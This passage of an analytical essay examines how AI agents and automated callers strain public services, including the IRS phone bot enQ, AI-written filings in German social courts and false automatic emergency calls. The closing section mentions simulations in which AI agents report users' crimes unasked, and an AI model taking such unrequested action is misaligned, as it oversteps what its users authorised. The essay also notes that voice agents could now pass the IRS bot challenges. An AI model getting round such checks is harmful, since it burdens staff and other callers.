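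Andrew Valiente, enQ's founder, blamed the IRS for the poor service and pointed out that it predated his company. He was right that enQ could not have caused most of the decline. The pandemic had closed offices, new tax laws had prompted many more questions, and the agency's customer service workforce had shrunk by more than 40% since 2010. Cassidy, Menendez and colleagues (2021), in *Senators Say Pay Option May Be Worsening IRS Phone Service*, found it "curious" that answer rates had fallen so sharply since enQ's calls began, but the timing is weak evidence that enQ was responsible. They asked the IRS to find out whether enQ had reduced the agency's phone capacity and, if so, to consider a law against interfering with tax administration.

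In principle, a bot that hands its place in the phone queue to a subscriber uses no more staff time than the subscriber would have used alone. It mostly changes who gets through. It does further harm if it fills the incoming lines, so that other callers are told to try later, or if an employee picks up and no subscriber is ready. In *The demise of the Practitioner Priority line and the rise of enQ*, a post on a forum for tax preparers, Drphibes claimed that enQ called about 20 IRS numbers day and night, assuming that some subscriber would want each place. If so, some of those places probably went unused.

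#### The challenge questions

On 14 October 2022, Timothy McCormally of the IRS announced a trial to screen out automated calls, which he blamed for making practitioners "spend a lot more time on hold", according to Tax Notes' *IRS Looking to Block Line-Jumping for Phone Calls* (2022). When the trial began a week later, callers to the practitioner line had to repeat a phrase or answer a simple sum, such as 4 + 1, and speech recognition software checked the reply. McCormally expected the software to disconnect autodialers because they typically could not speak phrases "without making a significant investment in technology", according to Journal of Accountancy's *IRS initiates pilot program to thwart line-jumping on PPS calls*.

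That morning, enQ suspended its service for three groups of IRS lines and told customers to try other departments while it worked on a solution. Current Federal Tax Developments' *IRS Appears to Start Pilot Program Aimed at Thwarting Automated Calling* predicted a long cycle of new filters and new ways around them.

The trial's first two months went badly. On 6 December, NAEA (2022), the association of federally licensed tax practitioners called enrolled agents, wrote to the IRS to ask it to pause the trial, which it said had made waits longer. One member in Indiana had needed 35 calls in a day to reach the hold queue, and got a challenge about one time in four. Another, in Arizona, passed the challenge three times and heard the "high call volume" message each time. In The Trusted Professional's *Association for Tax Pros Calls on IRS To Fix Phone Service*, a New York practitioner said she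 still got through with enQ, while a Colorado firm's vice president passed on complaints from people with Southern or foreign accents.

The IRS changed the system at the end of 2022, and waits fell. In January, its customer service chief, Kenneth Corbin, said that staff were answering practitioners' calls in under ten minutes. Journal of Accountancy's *Wait times for practitioner phone line reduced, IRS official says* (2023) reports that he credited the blocking of bots, but also 5,000 new employees and others returning to the phones. One lawyer remembered the period as "blissful" in Journal of Accountancy's *Tax pros give mixed reviews to wait times, service on PPS line*.

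The agency ended the trial on 31 March 2023. By the end of June, the average wait was 19 minutes, and some practitioners reported waits of an hour or two. Others were content, including one in Philadelphia who was waiting so little that she cancelled her subscription to a line-jumping service. Of 1,266 accountants who answered a survey that June, just over 40% found waits shorter than in earlier years, almost 31% found them longer and 28% saw no change.

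#### What the call counts suggest

Annual figures for the practitioner line are more informative than these accounts. The 2022 and 2023 figures come from Journal of Accountancy's *Taxpayer advocate*, and the 2026 figures come from the National Taxpayer Advocate (2026).

| Period | Calls received | Calls answered | Share answered | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2022 | 12.7 million | 2.0 million | 16% | 25 minutes |
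| Fiscal year 2023 | 6.7 million | 1.9 million | 29% | 16 minutes |
| 2026 filing season only | 1.0 million | 744,000 | 72% | 8 minutes |

Between 2022 and 2023, the share of calls answered nearly doubled, entirely because six million fewer calls came in. Staff answered slightly fewer calls than the year before. The trial ran for about five months of fiscal year 2023 and may have removed many bot calls. But a person who dials 35 times counts as 35 calls, so the total would also have fallen once people began to get through on the first try. The figures don't show how much of the drop came from the trial, from fewer repeat calls or from the new hiring.

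The case shows how much unanswered calls can multiply on an overloaded line, and how users of a queue-jumping tool push others to buy it. It is weaker evidence of how much an AI agent burdens staff, because enQ's subscribers spoke to staff themselves. The challenge questions would also work less well now. McCormally counted on bots needing a "significant investment" to pass them, but a voice agent on an ordinary subscription can repeat a phrase and add 4 and 1. The questions would now probably stop more people with accents than machines.

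### Do companies choose their hold times?

Some people will have little sympathy for a company whose phone queue fills with AI agents. The company decides how many people to employ, and it saves money whenever a customer gives up on a refund or a cancellation. On this view, long waits are a deliberate obstacle, and an agent that never hangs up only offsets the company's advantage.

The argument works well for large companies that profit when callers give up. If agents stay on the line, such a company no longer gains from long waits. It can hire more people, let customers claim refunds online or stop overcharging them, all of which would also help customers without agents. The company's intent hardly matters, because a manager who uses Erlang-A to plan staffing is relying on some callers to hang up, even if the manager wants nobody to suffer.

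But the company may instead limit AI callers' questions or hang up on them, as some health insurers reportedly do, because that is cheaper than hiring. Until it adds capacity, its employees handle the extra calls, and customers without agents wait longer. Neither group chose the hold times, so even where the objection is right about the company, it does not settle what an agent owes the people it delays.

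The objection fails for restaurants and repair shops, which have no hold-time policy and may lose a sale when they miss a call. It also fails for emergency and crisis lines, where nobody gains from a wait.

Public helplines are harder to judge because their staffing levels are a deliberate choice. In a normal year, Congress gives the IRS only enough money to answer about 60% of calls, according to a legal commentary on JD Supra. Long queues can push legislators to act. After the collapse of 2021, Congress gave the agency new money, and the 5,000 hires followed. Agents that expose a shortage might therefore do some good.

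But the response was slow and did not last. The IRS entered the 2026 filing season with a smaller workforce, as the National Taxpayer Advocate's *Annual Report to Congress* (2025) had warned. That season its staff answered 21% of calls across all lines, down from 25% a year earlier, and the average wait rose from 8 minutes to 14, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Taxpayer Advocate Tells Congress About IRS Hits and Misses This Tax Season*. A company that loses customers to long waits has a reason to hire within the year, but an IRS manager has to wait for the next budget, and more calls do not bring in more money.

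The people who have to wait had no part in setting the budget. When the IRS suspects identity theft, it holds a taxpayer's refund until she proves who she is, which many people have to do by phone. The National Taxpayer Advocate found that the level of service on that line was 21% in the 2026 season, even though the measure counts only callers who get past the first recorded prompts and join the queue. An agent that joins this queue to save its user an hour may delay someone who needs her refund to pay the rent.

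## Are AI-assisted requests overloading public services, and what can those services do?

Public offices have published almost nothing about phone calls from AI agents. They know more about written requests, because officials can often tell that a chatbot helped write a very long complaint full of invented court rulings. The evidence on public services is therefore mostly about AI-written text. It can show how demand changes when requests become easy to make, but not how long an AI agent keeps an official on the phone.

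### What counts as flooding

Administrative burden, the effort of dealing with government, keeps some people from making a request at all. Schmitz and colleagues explain this with a standard economic model, in which people file a request when the benefit they expect exceeds the cost of filing. In symbols, a person files if

*p* × *V* > *c*

where *p* is her chance of success, *V* is what she would gain and *c* is the cost in money, time and effort.

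Suppose a welfare office refuses a woman €300, and she has a one-in-three chance of winning an appeal, so appealing is worth €100 to her. If writing the appeal takes two evenings that she values at €120, she gives up. If a chatbot reduces the work to time she values at €5, she appeals. But a neighbour with only a 5% chance of winning the same amount also appeals, because appealing is worth €15 to him and takes the same €5 of time. Making appeals easier to write therefore brings in more bad claims as well as more good ones. Few people calculate like this, but the model often describes large groups well.

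Schmitz and colleagues define agentic flooding as a surge in the volume or complexity of requests, caused by AI agents interacting with a government service, that substantially strains the service. They call a rise in the number of requests quantitative flooding and a rise in the complexity of each request qualitative flooding. The distinction matters for the remedy because a limit of one complaint per person would stop someone from sending 50 letters but not from sending one 300-page letter.

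### The search for cases

Schmitz and colleagues looked for flooding in 12 countries and 13 areas of government, such as tax, health, courts and freedom of information. For each combination of country and area, a Google language model with web search suggested services that might be affected, 2,288 in all. The model then researched the candidates and reviewed its own findings, and one of the three researchers checked the results by hand. A case had to meet three criteria:

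- There was a plausible, specific way for AI to make requests to the service cheaper.
- Official statements or another good source showed a matching change in demand. Rising numbers alone were not enough.
- The government or a reputable outside source had publicly attributed the change to AI.

Only 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions met the criteria for inclusion, fewer than 4% of the candidates. The requirement that someone had publicly attributed the problem to AI ruled out more candidates than any other. Officials blamed AI in 58 of the 84 cases, and only outside sources blamed it in the other 26. Courts and legal services supplied 19 cases, the most of any area. Requests became more complex in 90% of cases and more numerous in 60%, and half the cases involved both.

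In 87% of cases, people used a language model to write something that sounded legally competent, then handled the rest of the process themselves. The researchers found no clear sign yet of agents navigating government websites on their own. That may be partly because officials can spot AI use in a rambling letter with false citations, but an online form filled in by an agent looks like any other.

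The dataset cannot show how common flooding is. The language model chose candidates that looked likely to be affected, so they are not a sample of all public services. The dataset also leaves out any service where nobody has publicly blamed AI, even if agents are overwhelming it. The 4% is the share of candidates that passed the search, and the true share of flooded services could be higher or lower.

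The dataset also cannot show that AI caused the surges. Demand also depends on prices, unemployment and changes in the law, and only 25 of the cases include figures over time. Some of those figures were already rising before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Schmitz and colleagues argue that any other explanation would have to show why many separate officials made the same mistake. This is reasonable, but the officials are not fully independent. They read the same news, and an overstretched office has a reason to prefer an explanation that does not involve its own decisions. The individual cases are more informative than the dataset as a whole.

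### German social courts

Germany's social courts review decisions by welfare offices, health insurers and pension funds. Claimants pay no court fee and need no lawyer. An ordinary claim took almost 14 months on average at the Duisburg court in 2025, so people who cannot wait can file an urgent application for a provisional order. According to Sozialgericht Duisburg's *Pressebericht 2025* (2026), they must show that their claim is probably right and the matter is urgent.

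Schmitz and colleagues describe a 55% rise in the caseload of some German social courts in 2025, which the courts largely attribute to AI. But that figure covers only urgent applications in the state of North Rhine-Westphalia, according to *KI belastet Sozialgerichte und gefährdet Ansprüche* (2026), by the judges' association Neue Richter*innenvereinigung. Ordinary claims, which are far more numerous, rose by 9%, and the two together rose by about 13%.

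| New cases | 2016 | 2024 | 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Rhine-Westphalia, ordinary claims | 80,052 | 60,671 | 66,308 | +9% |
| North Rhine-Westphalia, urgent applications | 8,569 | 4,888 | about 7,600 | +55% |
| Duisburg, all cases | 13,343 | 9,570 | 10,850 | +13% |
| Hesse, all cases | 23,289 | 17,067 | 20,330 | +19% |

The state figures come from two Justiz NRW publications, *Geschäftsentwicklung der Klagen vor den Sozialgerichten* (2026) and *Geschäftsentwicklung der Anträge auf einstweiligen Rechtsschutz vor den Sozialgerichten* (2026), with the 55% applied to the 2024 total. The Hesse figures come from *Die hessische Sozialgerichtsbarkeit 2025/2026* (2026), the annual report of the Hessisches Landessozialgericht, the state's higher social court.

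In every row, the 2025 figure was still below the 2016 figure. The surge followed a long decline. New cases nationwide fell by 182,099 between 2010 and 2024, according to the welfare association VdK (2026), which attributes much of the decline to lost trust in the courts. Large surges have also happened without AI. In 2018, new health insurance cases in Hesse jumped from 4,560 to 10,720 while hospitals and insurers were suing each other over bills.

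The rise has since accelerated. Hesse's courts received 6,138 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 46% more than a year earlier, and at that pace the year's total would exceed 2016's. Nationally, urgent applications against jobcentres, the offices that pay basic welfare benefits, were 125% higher in January to July 2026 than in the same months of 2025. *Zwischen Ebbe und Flut* (Sell 2026) reports this increase, citing a study by the consultant Gwendolyn Stilling that welfare groups have promoted.

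#### How much of the rise is due to AI?

The judges who blame AI have good reason to. Sozialgericht Duisburg noticed the jump in the second half of 2025, mostly in applications from people without a lawyer, and many of the texts cited rulings that do not exist. Judges in Hanover, Kiel, Dresden and Leipzig also see more such texts, according to Walsroder Zeitung's *Sozialgerichte* (2026), but the courts do not count them.

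Other causes also contributed. Duisburg saw many disputes over assistants for disabled children in nurseries, mostly filed as urgent applications, after a regional authority changed how it approved these assistants. Hessisches Landessozialgericht points to rising living costs. Parliament also tightened basic welfare, but the new rules took effect on 1 July 2026, so they can directly explain only the last month of the 125% rise.

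Written objections to jobcentres rose by 31% in the same seven months, a quarter as fast as urgent applications to the courts. This gap does suggest a role for AI. People who disagree with a jobcentre normally start with an objection, so if jobcentres had merely made more bad decisions, the two should have risen at more similar rates. The gap could come from harsher decisions that leave people without any money, or from chatbots. According to the Neue Richter*innenvereinigung, chatbots sometimes advise people to go straight to court before they have even applied to the jobcentre.

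#### What the filings cost the courts

A judge has to read and check everything a claimant submits. Urgent applications now often run to 20 pages or more, and Die Sachsen News' *Bericht* (2026) mentions claims of up to 300 pages in Saxony. At two minutes a page, 300 pages would take ten hours. Schmitz and colleagues found letters of more than 4,000 pages. According to the Hessisches Landessozialgericht, claimants often answer a court's questions incompletely, with another long AI text that contains new false citations. Some claimants trust the chatbot's account of the law more than the court's.

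A fall in the number of judges made the strain worse in Duisburg. New cases per full-time judge rose by 21%, from 306 to 369. About a third of that increase came from the drop in full-time judge posts from 31.3 to 29.4.

The courts have coped so far. In Duisburg, ordinary claims took less time in 2025 than in 2024, and urgent cases took 1.65 months on average, up from 1.6. Sozialgericht Gelsenkirchen's *Pressemappe 2026* (2026) reports 11.6% more completed cases and almost unchanged times for urgent ones. These averages cover only completed cases, so they will reflect a growing backlog only later. Christine Fuchsloch, president of the Federal Social Court, is more worried about 2026. In an interview with Rath in *Künstliche Intelligenz vor Gericht* (2026), she warned that the mass of urgent cases could block the courts.

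### Freedom of information in Australia

Freedom-of-information laws let people ask the government for documents. An official then has to search for them, read them and decide what to release, so a request that takes a minute to write can take days to answer. Requesters also face one less limit than claimants in the social courts, because they don't need to have lost money or qualify for a benefit.

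Australia's government has considered bringing back fees for such requests, citing a wave of AI-generated submissions. Schmitz and colleagues class the case as a rise in the number of requests but not in their complexity. According to a 2025 Guardian headline they cite, the opposition and independent members of parliament called the proposed changes "undemocratic" and accused the government of an "addiction to secrecy".

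This is the weakest of the three cases as evidence about AI. The government making the claim would face fewer awkward questions if fees deterred people from asking, though the claim may still be true. The government could support it by publishing the number of requests per person. A cap on each requester would solve most of the problem if a few accounts sent thousands of requests, but it would do nothing if thousands of people sent one each. In that case, the government would have to explain why it should charge people for using a right.

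### Complaints to a US consumer bureau

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) forwards complaints about banks, lenders and credit bureaus to the companies to answer. It received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, up from about 3.2 million in 2024, and 88% were about credit reports, according to the law firm Orrick's *CFPB reports complaint volume doubled in 2025* (2026). The 2025 total excludes repeat complaints by the same person about the same issue, according to the CFPB (2026). The bureau sent 5.9 million to more than 4,000 companies, whose staff do much of the work of handling them.

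The growth began well before AI agents. The bureau received just over 150,000 complaints about credit reports in 2019. In January 2023, weeks after the release of ChatGPT, it received about 70,000, according to Mondaq's *Credit Reporting*. That was already more than five times the 2019 monthly average. By October 2025 the monthly figure had passed 460,000.

AI is only one of the causes the bureau names. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB announces major overhaul of consumer complaint system* (2026) lists the others as social media influencers who urge people to complain, credit repair firms, and businesses that dispute true but unfavourable entries to raise a customer's score. AI probably helps all of them. A credit repair firm that once copied a template can now have a model write a different letter for each customer, which makes mass filing harder to spot.

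The CFPB says abuse of its complaint process slows the handling of legitimate complaints. In response, it now requires users to log in with two-factor authentication and say whether they are filing for someone else. It also plans to check addresses, and tells people that they must first take a dispute to the credit bureau concerned, according to Orrick (2026).

Consumer advocates object most to the last of these. Chi Chi Wu of the National Consumer Law Center (2026) called it an apparent "effort to stifle complaints" and said the law that created the bureau doesn't require people to go to the credit bureau first. According to the center's *New Actions Targeted at Discouraging People from Challenging the Big Three*, the new notices appear before every complaint, so even a homeowner with a mortgage problem has to get past a barrier that the bureau built against credit repair firms.

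### Valid claims or waste?

Welfare groups see the German surge differently from the judges. In their view, the jobcentres caused much of the courts' work, and chatbots have helped people to challenge decisions. Sell reports that in 2025 about a third of completed court claims against jobcentres, and between a quarter and a third of objections, led to at least a partial correction. Just over half of the successful objections succeeded because the jobcentre had made a mistake or failed to act.

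Many of these people could not get help elsewhere. The state pays a lawyer €42 for advising a low-income client, and the number of lawyers who specialise in social law has been falling for years. Sozialgericht Duisburg, which complains about AI texts, also acknowledges that people use chatbots because they cannot find a specialist or do not write German well. Schmitz and colleagues note that some governments assume, when they budget for benefits, that many eligible people will never claim. When those people do claim, they strain the budget, but the state had promised to pay them that money.

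The American figures also offer some support for this view. The three big credit bureaus closed 2.1 million complaints in 2025 with a remedy other than money, up from 1.3 million in 2024. Complaints of all kinds rose by about 3.4 million in the same period, so there was roughly one additional remedy for every four additional complaints. But a remedy does not prove that the credit report was wrong, since a company may find it cheaper to delete an entry than to investigate it. The bureaus have also recorded their responses inconsistently, according to the Orrick account.

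#### What success rates can show

The courts' success rates fell slightly in 2025, but this is weak evidence that the additional cases are worthless. In Saxony, claimants won at least part of their case in 21.2% of the claims that judges decided in 2025, down from 23.4% in 2024, according to Sächsisches Landessozialgericht's *Jahrespressebericht der Sächsischen Sozialgerichtsbarkeit 2025* (2026). At the Detmold court in North Rhine-Westphalia, the rate for all claims fell from 37.1% to 33.8%, according to Sozialgericht Detmold's *Pressemitteilung Geschäftsentwicklung 2025*. Claims in both places take more than 19 months on average, so most of those completed in 2025 date from before the surge.

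Urgent applications are a better test, because courts decide them within weeks. Their success rate in Saxony fell from 26.1% to 24.4%. Nationally, urgent applications to the social courts rose by 47% in 2025, according to a judges' journal survey cited by Walsroder Zeitung. If Saxony had seen the same growth and every additional application had failed, the rate would have dropped to about 18%. This comparison is rough, because growth in Saxony may have been slower and the success rate varies a lot anyway. It rose from 27% in 2021 to 37% in 2022, for example. Still, the Saxon figures do not suggest a large increase in hopeless cases.

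Success rates also leave out cases that end before a decision. In Saxony, authorities conceded 1,403 claims in 2025, nearly twice the 756 that claimants won fully or partly before a judge. But claimants also withdrew 5,643.

Some court filings waste time even though the underlying claim is justified. The Neue Richter*innenvereinigung describes chatbots that draft an urgent application for unemployment benefit without mentioning that the claimant must first register as unemployed. She may be entitled to the money, but the court has to turn her down, and she loses weeks. Her case involves both a real need for help and an application to the wrong place, and classifying it as only a failed claim or only an unmet need would hide one of these.

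Courts could separate these groups with a fairly small study. They would ask claimants in a random sample of cases whether they had used AI, and promise that the answer would not affect the outcome. Researchers would compare assisted and unassisted cases of the same kind in the same court and month, counting concessions by the authority as successes. An independent lawyer would reread the failed cases to find valid claims that had been presented badly. Clerks and judges would log their time.

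The results would give the staff time spent per justified claim, calculated as the average time per case divided by the share of cases that are justified. If a case takes four hours, the court spends 16 hours per justified claim when a quarter of cases are justified, and 80 hours when only one in 20 is. The public may well be willing to pay for 16 hours of staff time to correct a wrongful welfare cut, but less willing to pay for 80.

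### What services can do, and who pays for it

Governments responded explicitly in 56% of the 84 cases, often only by publishing advice on how to use AI. Schmitz and colleagues sort the possible responses into those that reduce demand and those that increase capacity. They group fees, caps, identity checks and closed channels as friction and give no separate figure for each.

| Response | Share of the 84 cases | Advantage | Drawback |
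|---|---|---|---|
| Friction: fees, rate caps, identity checks, closed digital channels | 17% (14 cases) | Fast, with many precedents | Keeps out people with valid claims |
| Redesigned forms and procedures | 15% (13 cases, all small changes) | Can make requests easier for everyone | Large reforms take years |
| AI in processing | 25% (21 cases) | Can grow along with demand | Legal limits on automated decisions; errors |
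| Lower payments or narrower eligibility | Not given | Works however capable agents become | Cuts help to people who need it |

#### Fees

A fee makes filing costly again, and refunding it to successful claimants deters weak claims more than strong ones. A person then files if *p* × *V* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f*, where *f* is the fee. With a €30 fee, the neighbour with a 5% chance would expect to lose €28.50 in fees and spend €5 worth of effort on a claim with an expected value of €15, so he would drop it. The woman with a one-in-three chance would still file, because her expected cost, including effort, would be €25 and her claim's expected value is €100.

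This works in theory because the formula leaves out whether she has €30. Someone whose benefits have just stopped may not, and urgent applications exist for people like her. The Hessisches Landessozialgericht argues for fees in social courts, with legal aid for people who cannot pay, as in other German courts. But in the first quarter of 2026, 37% of new cases in Hesse concerned benefits that go only to people with little money. If legal aid covered nearly all of these claimants, the fee would deter few people in the area where the surge is largest, and the court would have thousands of legal aid forms to check.

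At their conference in November 2026, Germany's state justice ministers nevertheless called for measures against AI-generated urgent applications, possibly including a "protective fee", taz reported. *Justizministerkonferenz 2026* (Schebitz, 2026) describes the idea as a personal contribution for urgent applications written with AI. A charge on AI texts alone would be a poor choice because courts cannot reliably tell who used a chatbot, and people who used one because their German is weak would pay more than those who write well.

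Schmitz and colleagues claim that friction can be added quickly, which is true of fees where a payment system exists and the law allows them. But many jurisdictions forbid charges for welfare applications, and the German ministers were still discussing a fee more than a year after Duisburg noticed the surge.

#### Caps, identity checks and closed channels

A cap on requests per person is fairer than a fee because it restricts only people who file many requests. It would suit a freedom-of-information office that receives thousands of requests from a few accounts. It would not help the social courts much if most of their new applicants file only once. A cap works only if the office knows who is filing. Otherwise, one person can file under 50 names.

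The main argument for an official login that proves who someone is, known as digital identity, is that it lets services enforce caps on each person's requests. More than 100 jurisdictions already have some form of it. A login can also fill in details the state already holds, which saves work for the applicant and the official. However, a strict check can exclude people without a stable address, a smartphone or valid papers, so an office that requires one needs to give them another way to use the service.

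The bluntest option is to close the digital channel. During a public consultation, Japanese authorities blocked submissions from certain IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections. An office can do this within hours, and it can also require people to come in person. But closing the channel would do the most harm to people who are disabled, live far away or cannot take time off work, and they are among the people agents could help most.

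Friction burdens poor and vulnerable people most because they have the least money, time and confidence to overcome it. Capable agents may widen the gap, because if an office adds steps that a paid agent completes easily, the steps will burden only people without an agent. Website tests meant to keep out software no longer work reliably, and phone puzzles like those the IRS tried would now work no better. Agents can also fill in longer forms easily.

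#### Better forms and AI for officials

A well-designed form could prevent some of the mistakes German judges describe. It could include a question about whether the claimant has already applied to the jobcentre and, if she hasn't, give her the right link to do so before a case begins. It could have separate boxes for the decision she disputes, the amount and the reason for urgency, each with a word limit. This form would be easier for an AI agent to complete than a free-form letter, and a judge could read the result in minutes.

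People who struggle with forms need help from a person. The Frankfurt social court is testing a video service in which claimants explain their case to a court employee, who writes it down. The Neue Richter*innenvereinigung proposes simple, assisted digital access to the social courts. These services take staff time at the start, but a ten-minute conversation may save a judge from reading 300 pages.

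Governments have so far made much smaller changes. South Korea, for example, introduced a service that checks whether case numbers are genuine. Broad redesign often needs new laws and cooperation between agencies, so it rarely arrives in time for a surge already under way.

Giving officials AI tools is the most common response in the dataset. Brazil has improved its detection of fake medical certificates made with AI, and British planning offices use AI to sort public comments. The Hessisches Landessozialgericht, a German social court, wants software that registers cases, checks claimants' income and assets, summarises long filings and verifies citations. Verifying citations is the safest of these uses because the only question is whether a cited ruling exists. Summaries are riskier because the software may leave out the one valid argument in a long filing, and a judge who relies on the summary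 will never see it.

### Finding exposed services before a surge

Governments tend to add friction because it is all they can arrange once a surge has begun. To avoid this, Schmitz and colleagues propose an exposure audit, in which a government rates how at risk each service is of being flooded with requests and prepares the most exposed ones first. Their risk matrix lists 13 factors. Some concern the likelihood of flooding, such as how capable and affordable agents are, how easily they can use the service, how much effort a request used to take and how much a successful one is worth. The rest concern the damage, including how well the office can adapt to more work, whether the law requires it to answer every request, and whether its budget assumes that many people will not claim.

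To judge its risk of overload, a service can first ask whether a successful request brings in real money or obliges officials to do a lot of work, and whether demand has stayed low mainly because requests were difficult to write. For the German social courts in 2022, the answer to both would have been yes. Claims decide whether people can pay their rent, judges must consider every page, and the main obstacle was knowing how to write to a court. An annual tax return also takes effort and may bring a refund, but the limit of one return per person restrains the volume.

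The matrix is still a hypothesis. Its factors come largely from theory and earlier surges, and the researchers did not place their 84 cases in it. They suggest testing it within a single jurisdiction. A government could do this cheaply by scoring all its services now, publishing the scores and checking a year later whether the services with the highest scores had the largest surges. It should also measure the effects of its responses, including how many eligible people stopped applying. Otherwise, a fee that cuts the queue by a third would look like a success even if most of those who left had valid claims.

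## When should an agent contact an emergency line, a crisis line or the police?

Emergency operators have to find out whether somebody needs help, so they can't simply hang up on an AI agent as a restaurant can. Strathcona County's *Increase in non-emergency calls to 9-1-1* (2023) explains that operators in this part of Canada treat every 911 call as an emergency until the caller says it is not, and call back people who hang up. A false call therefore takes staff time even if nobody speaks, and may delay help for someone having a heart attack. But failing to call can be just as serious, since an unconscious user can't call for help herself.

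Phones, watches and burglar alarms have called for help automatically for years. Their record shows how often such calls are false alarms and the resources needed to check them, but not how well a language model would recognise an emergency.

### Phones that dial by themselves

Apple's iPhone 14, released in 2022, calls emergency services when its sensors detect what looks like a severe car crash. An alarm sounds first, and the user has 20 seconds to cancel. If the user does nothing, a recorded voice tells the operator that the phone's owner has been in a severe crash and is not responding. Skiers' falls and sudden stops can also trigger the call, and skiers often don't notice the alarm because the phone is deep in a pocket. The Colorado Sun reported that dispatchers in Summit County, Colorado, received 71 automatic alerts from skiers' iPhones and Apple Watches in one weekend in December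 2022, and that none involved an emergency.

Eastman's *Apple crash alerts from skiers frustrate 911 teams* reports that the county received 111 such alerts in November, 338 in December and 524 in January. Two call-takers looked into every one, and if a skier did not answer a return call, the ski patrol went to the phone's coordinates. Trina Dummer, who ran the centre, said the alerts were "desensitizing us a little bit". That could slow the response to a real crash, an effect that a count of staff minutes would miss. Fox Business' *Apple crash detection software triggers fake 911 calls* reported 155 false calls that winter in the Minnesota county with the state's largest ski resort.

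The feature also detected real emergencies. In the week of the Colorado Sun report, two iPhones alerted dispatchers in Vail at the same time, and both owners had been in a car crash. Dispatchers in neighbouring Pitkin County had helped fallen hikers after the hikers' watches called.

The Android case of 2023 was much larger. A 2016 law in India required phones to have a physical panic button, so that a woman under attack could call for help quickly. Manufacturers spread the feature worldwide. After an update, pressing the power button five times dialled the emergency number, even on a locked phone in a bag. The European Emergency Number Association's *The False Call Mystery* (2023) reports about 10,000 extra false calls a week in Sweden. The Canadian call centres in its survey had 56,700 more false calls in May 2023 than in May 2022, a rise of 54.6%. In the US, NENA's *Update on Android Emergency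 SOS Feature & Accidental 9-1-1 Calls* reports that total call volumes rose by as much as 30% at some centres, mostly because of the shortcut.

Devon and Cornwall Police's *Silent 999 calls* reports 169 silent calls in 19 hours on 18 June 2023. The force told the BBC that each takes 20 minutes to deal with, according to The Next Web. At that rate, the calls created about 56 hours of work, enough to occupy three people for the whole 19 hours. The true average may be lower, since some people presumably answer the return call at once and apologise.

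Samsung fixed the problem by having the phone ask the user before it dials. EENA says this update and those from other manufacturers largely resolved the surge, although they took months to reach every phone. False calls in general remain common. They made up 72% of emergency calls in Portugal, the highest share among the EU countries compared by the European Commission (2024).

### Why most automatic alarms are false

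Even a very reliable detector will produce mostly false alarms if real emergencies are rare enough. Suppose that 10 million devices can call an emergency line, and that each has one false trigger per 100,000 days of use, or about one every 274 years. Together they make

10,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 100 false calls a day.

If they also detect five real emergencies a day, the share of calls that are false is

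100 ÷ (100 + 5) = 95%.

Even if the device had a 99.999% chance of raising no false alarm on any given day, the operator would find nothing wrong in 19 out of 20 calls. For half the calls to be real, the device could raise only one false alarm per 2 million device-days.

The average also doesn't show how errors cluster. Apple's false calls came from ski slopes on busy weekends and went to dispatch centres with one or two people on duty. False calls from AI agents could cluster in time as well as place, because thousands of copies of one model might misread the same hoax about a gas leak on the same evening.

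Asking the user first prevents many false calls, but the effect depends on what the device does when the user doesn't reply. Apple's phones call unless the user cancels, while Samsung's updated phones call only if the user confirms. Suppose 100 people have a false alarm and five are in real danger. Of the 100, 90 reply that they are fine and ten don't notice the question. Of the five, three ask for help and two can't respond. Apple's rule would result in ten false calls and a call for all five people in danger. Samsung's would result in no false calls, but no call for the two who can't respond.

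| Rule | False calls a day | Real emergencies reported | Real emergencies missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call immediately | 100 | 5 | 0 |
| Ask, then call unless the user cancels | 10 | 5, after a short delay | 0 |
| Ask, then call only if the user confirms | 0 | 3 | 2 |

With these numbers, calling when the user doesn't answer looks much better than either alternative, but it relies on users noticing the question. If only ten of the 100 noticed, as might happen on a ski slope, 90 false calls would still go out. Requiring confirmation suits a button that people press by accident, because someone who pressed it on purpose can usually confirm. It would be a poor rule for crash detection, because the user may be unconscious.

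### How police verify burglar alarms

Between 94% and 99% of US police responses to burglar alarms are to false alarms, according to *Burglary reduction and improved police performance through private alarm response* (Blackstone, Hakim and Meehan, 2020). CBS News reported in *Pittsburgh police to change burglar call response, saying "overwhelming majority" are false* that police there found 39 of nearly 9,100 alarm calls in 2023 led to a police report, and only six of those involved a real alarm, a break-in in progress or a suspect nearby.

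Salt Lake City stopped sending officers to unverified burglar alarms in December 2000. Since then an eyewitness, usually a private guard, has had to confirm that something suspicious is happening before police come. Alarm responses fell from 9,439 in 2000 to 898 in 2001, which freed 8,482 officer hours, according to Salt Lake City Police Department's *Verified Response*. Customers could pay as little as $5 a month more for the guards, and no longer risked a $100 fine for a false alarm. They may well have got faster help too, since police had taken 40 minutes on average to reach an alarm in the city and private firms typically take 6 to 15.

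To separate the rule's effect from other trends, Blackstone and colleagues compared Salt Lake City with a statistical composite of similar cities that had not adopted it, and estimated that the rule reduced false alarms by 87%. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing describes decreases of around 90% as typical, but only three of the eight communities in Blackstone and colleagues' data come close. False alarms fell by 97% in two years in Milwaukee, but by 8% in Aurora, Colorado.

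British police require verification of alarm reports and penalise repeated false alarms. According to NSI (2026), which approves alarm installers, a monitored alarm must have a police registration number, which the monitoring centre must quote when reporting a confirmed activation. Devon and Cornwall Police's *Freedom of Information (FOI) Act request ref* (2024) sets out the national rule that police withdraw their response after three false intruder alarms in 12 months, or two from a hold-up alarm. Police respond to an unmonitored alarm only if a person at the scene reports evidence of a crime.

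These rules make alarm owners pay for checking, and the registration number lets police identify the worst systems. A developer of AI agents could copy much of this by employing people to review each alert before anyone dials 999 or 911. The penalty is harder to copy. Police can reasonably stop protecting a warehouse after three false alarms, but few people would accept an ambulance service ignoring a person whose assistant had been wrong three times. Salt Lake City police make a similar distinction by still responding to panic and duress alarms without verification, even though 99% of those are also false.

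### Agents that report crimes unasked

Unlike a crash detector, which responds to a jolt, an AI agent with access to email and accounts can infer that somebody is committing a crime and may have the tools to report it. The evidence for this comes from simulations in which models wrote emails, so it does not show how an agent would behave on the phone.

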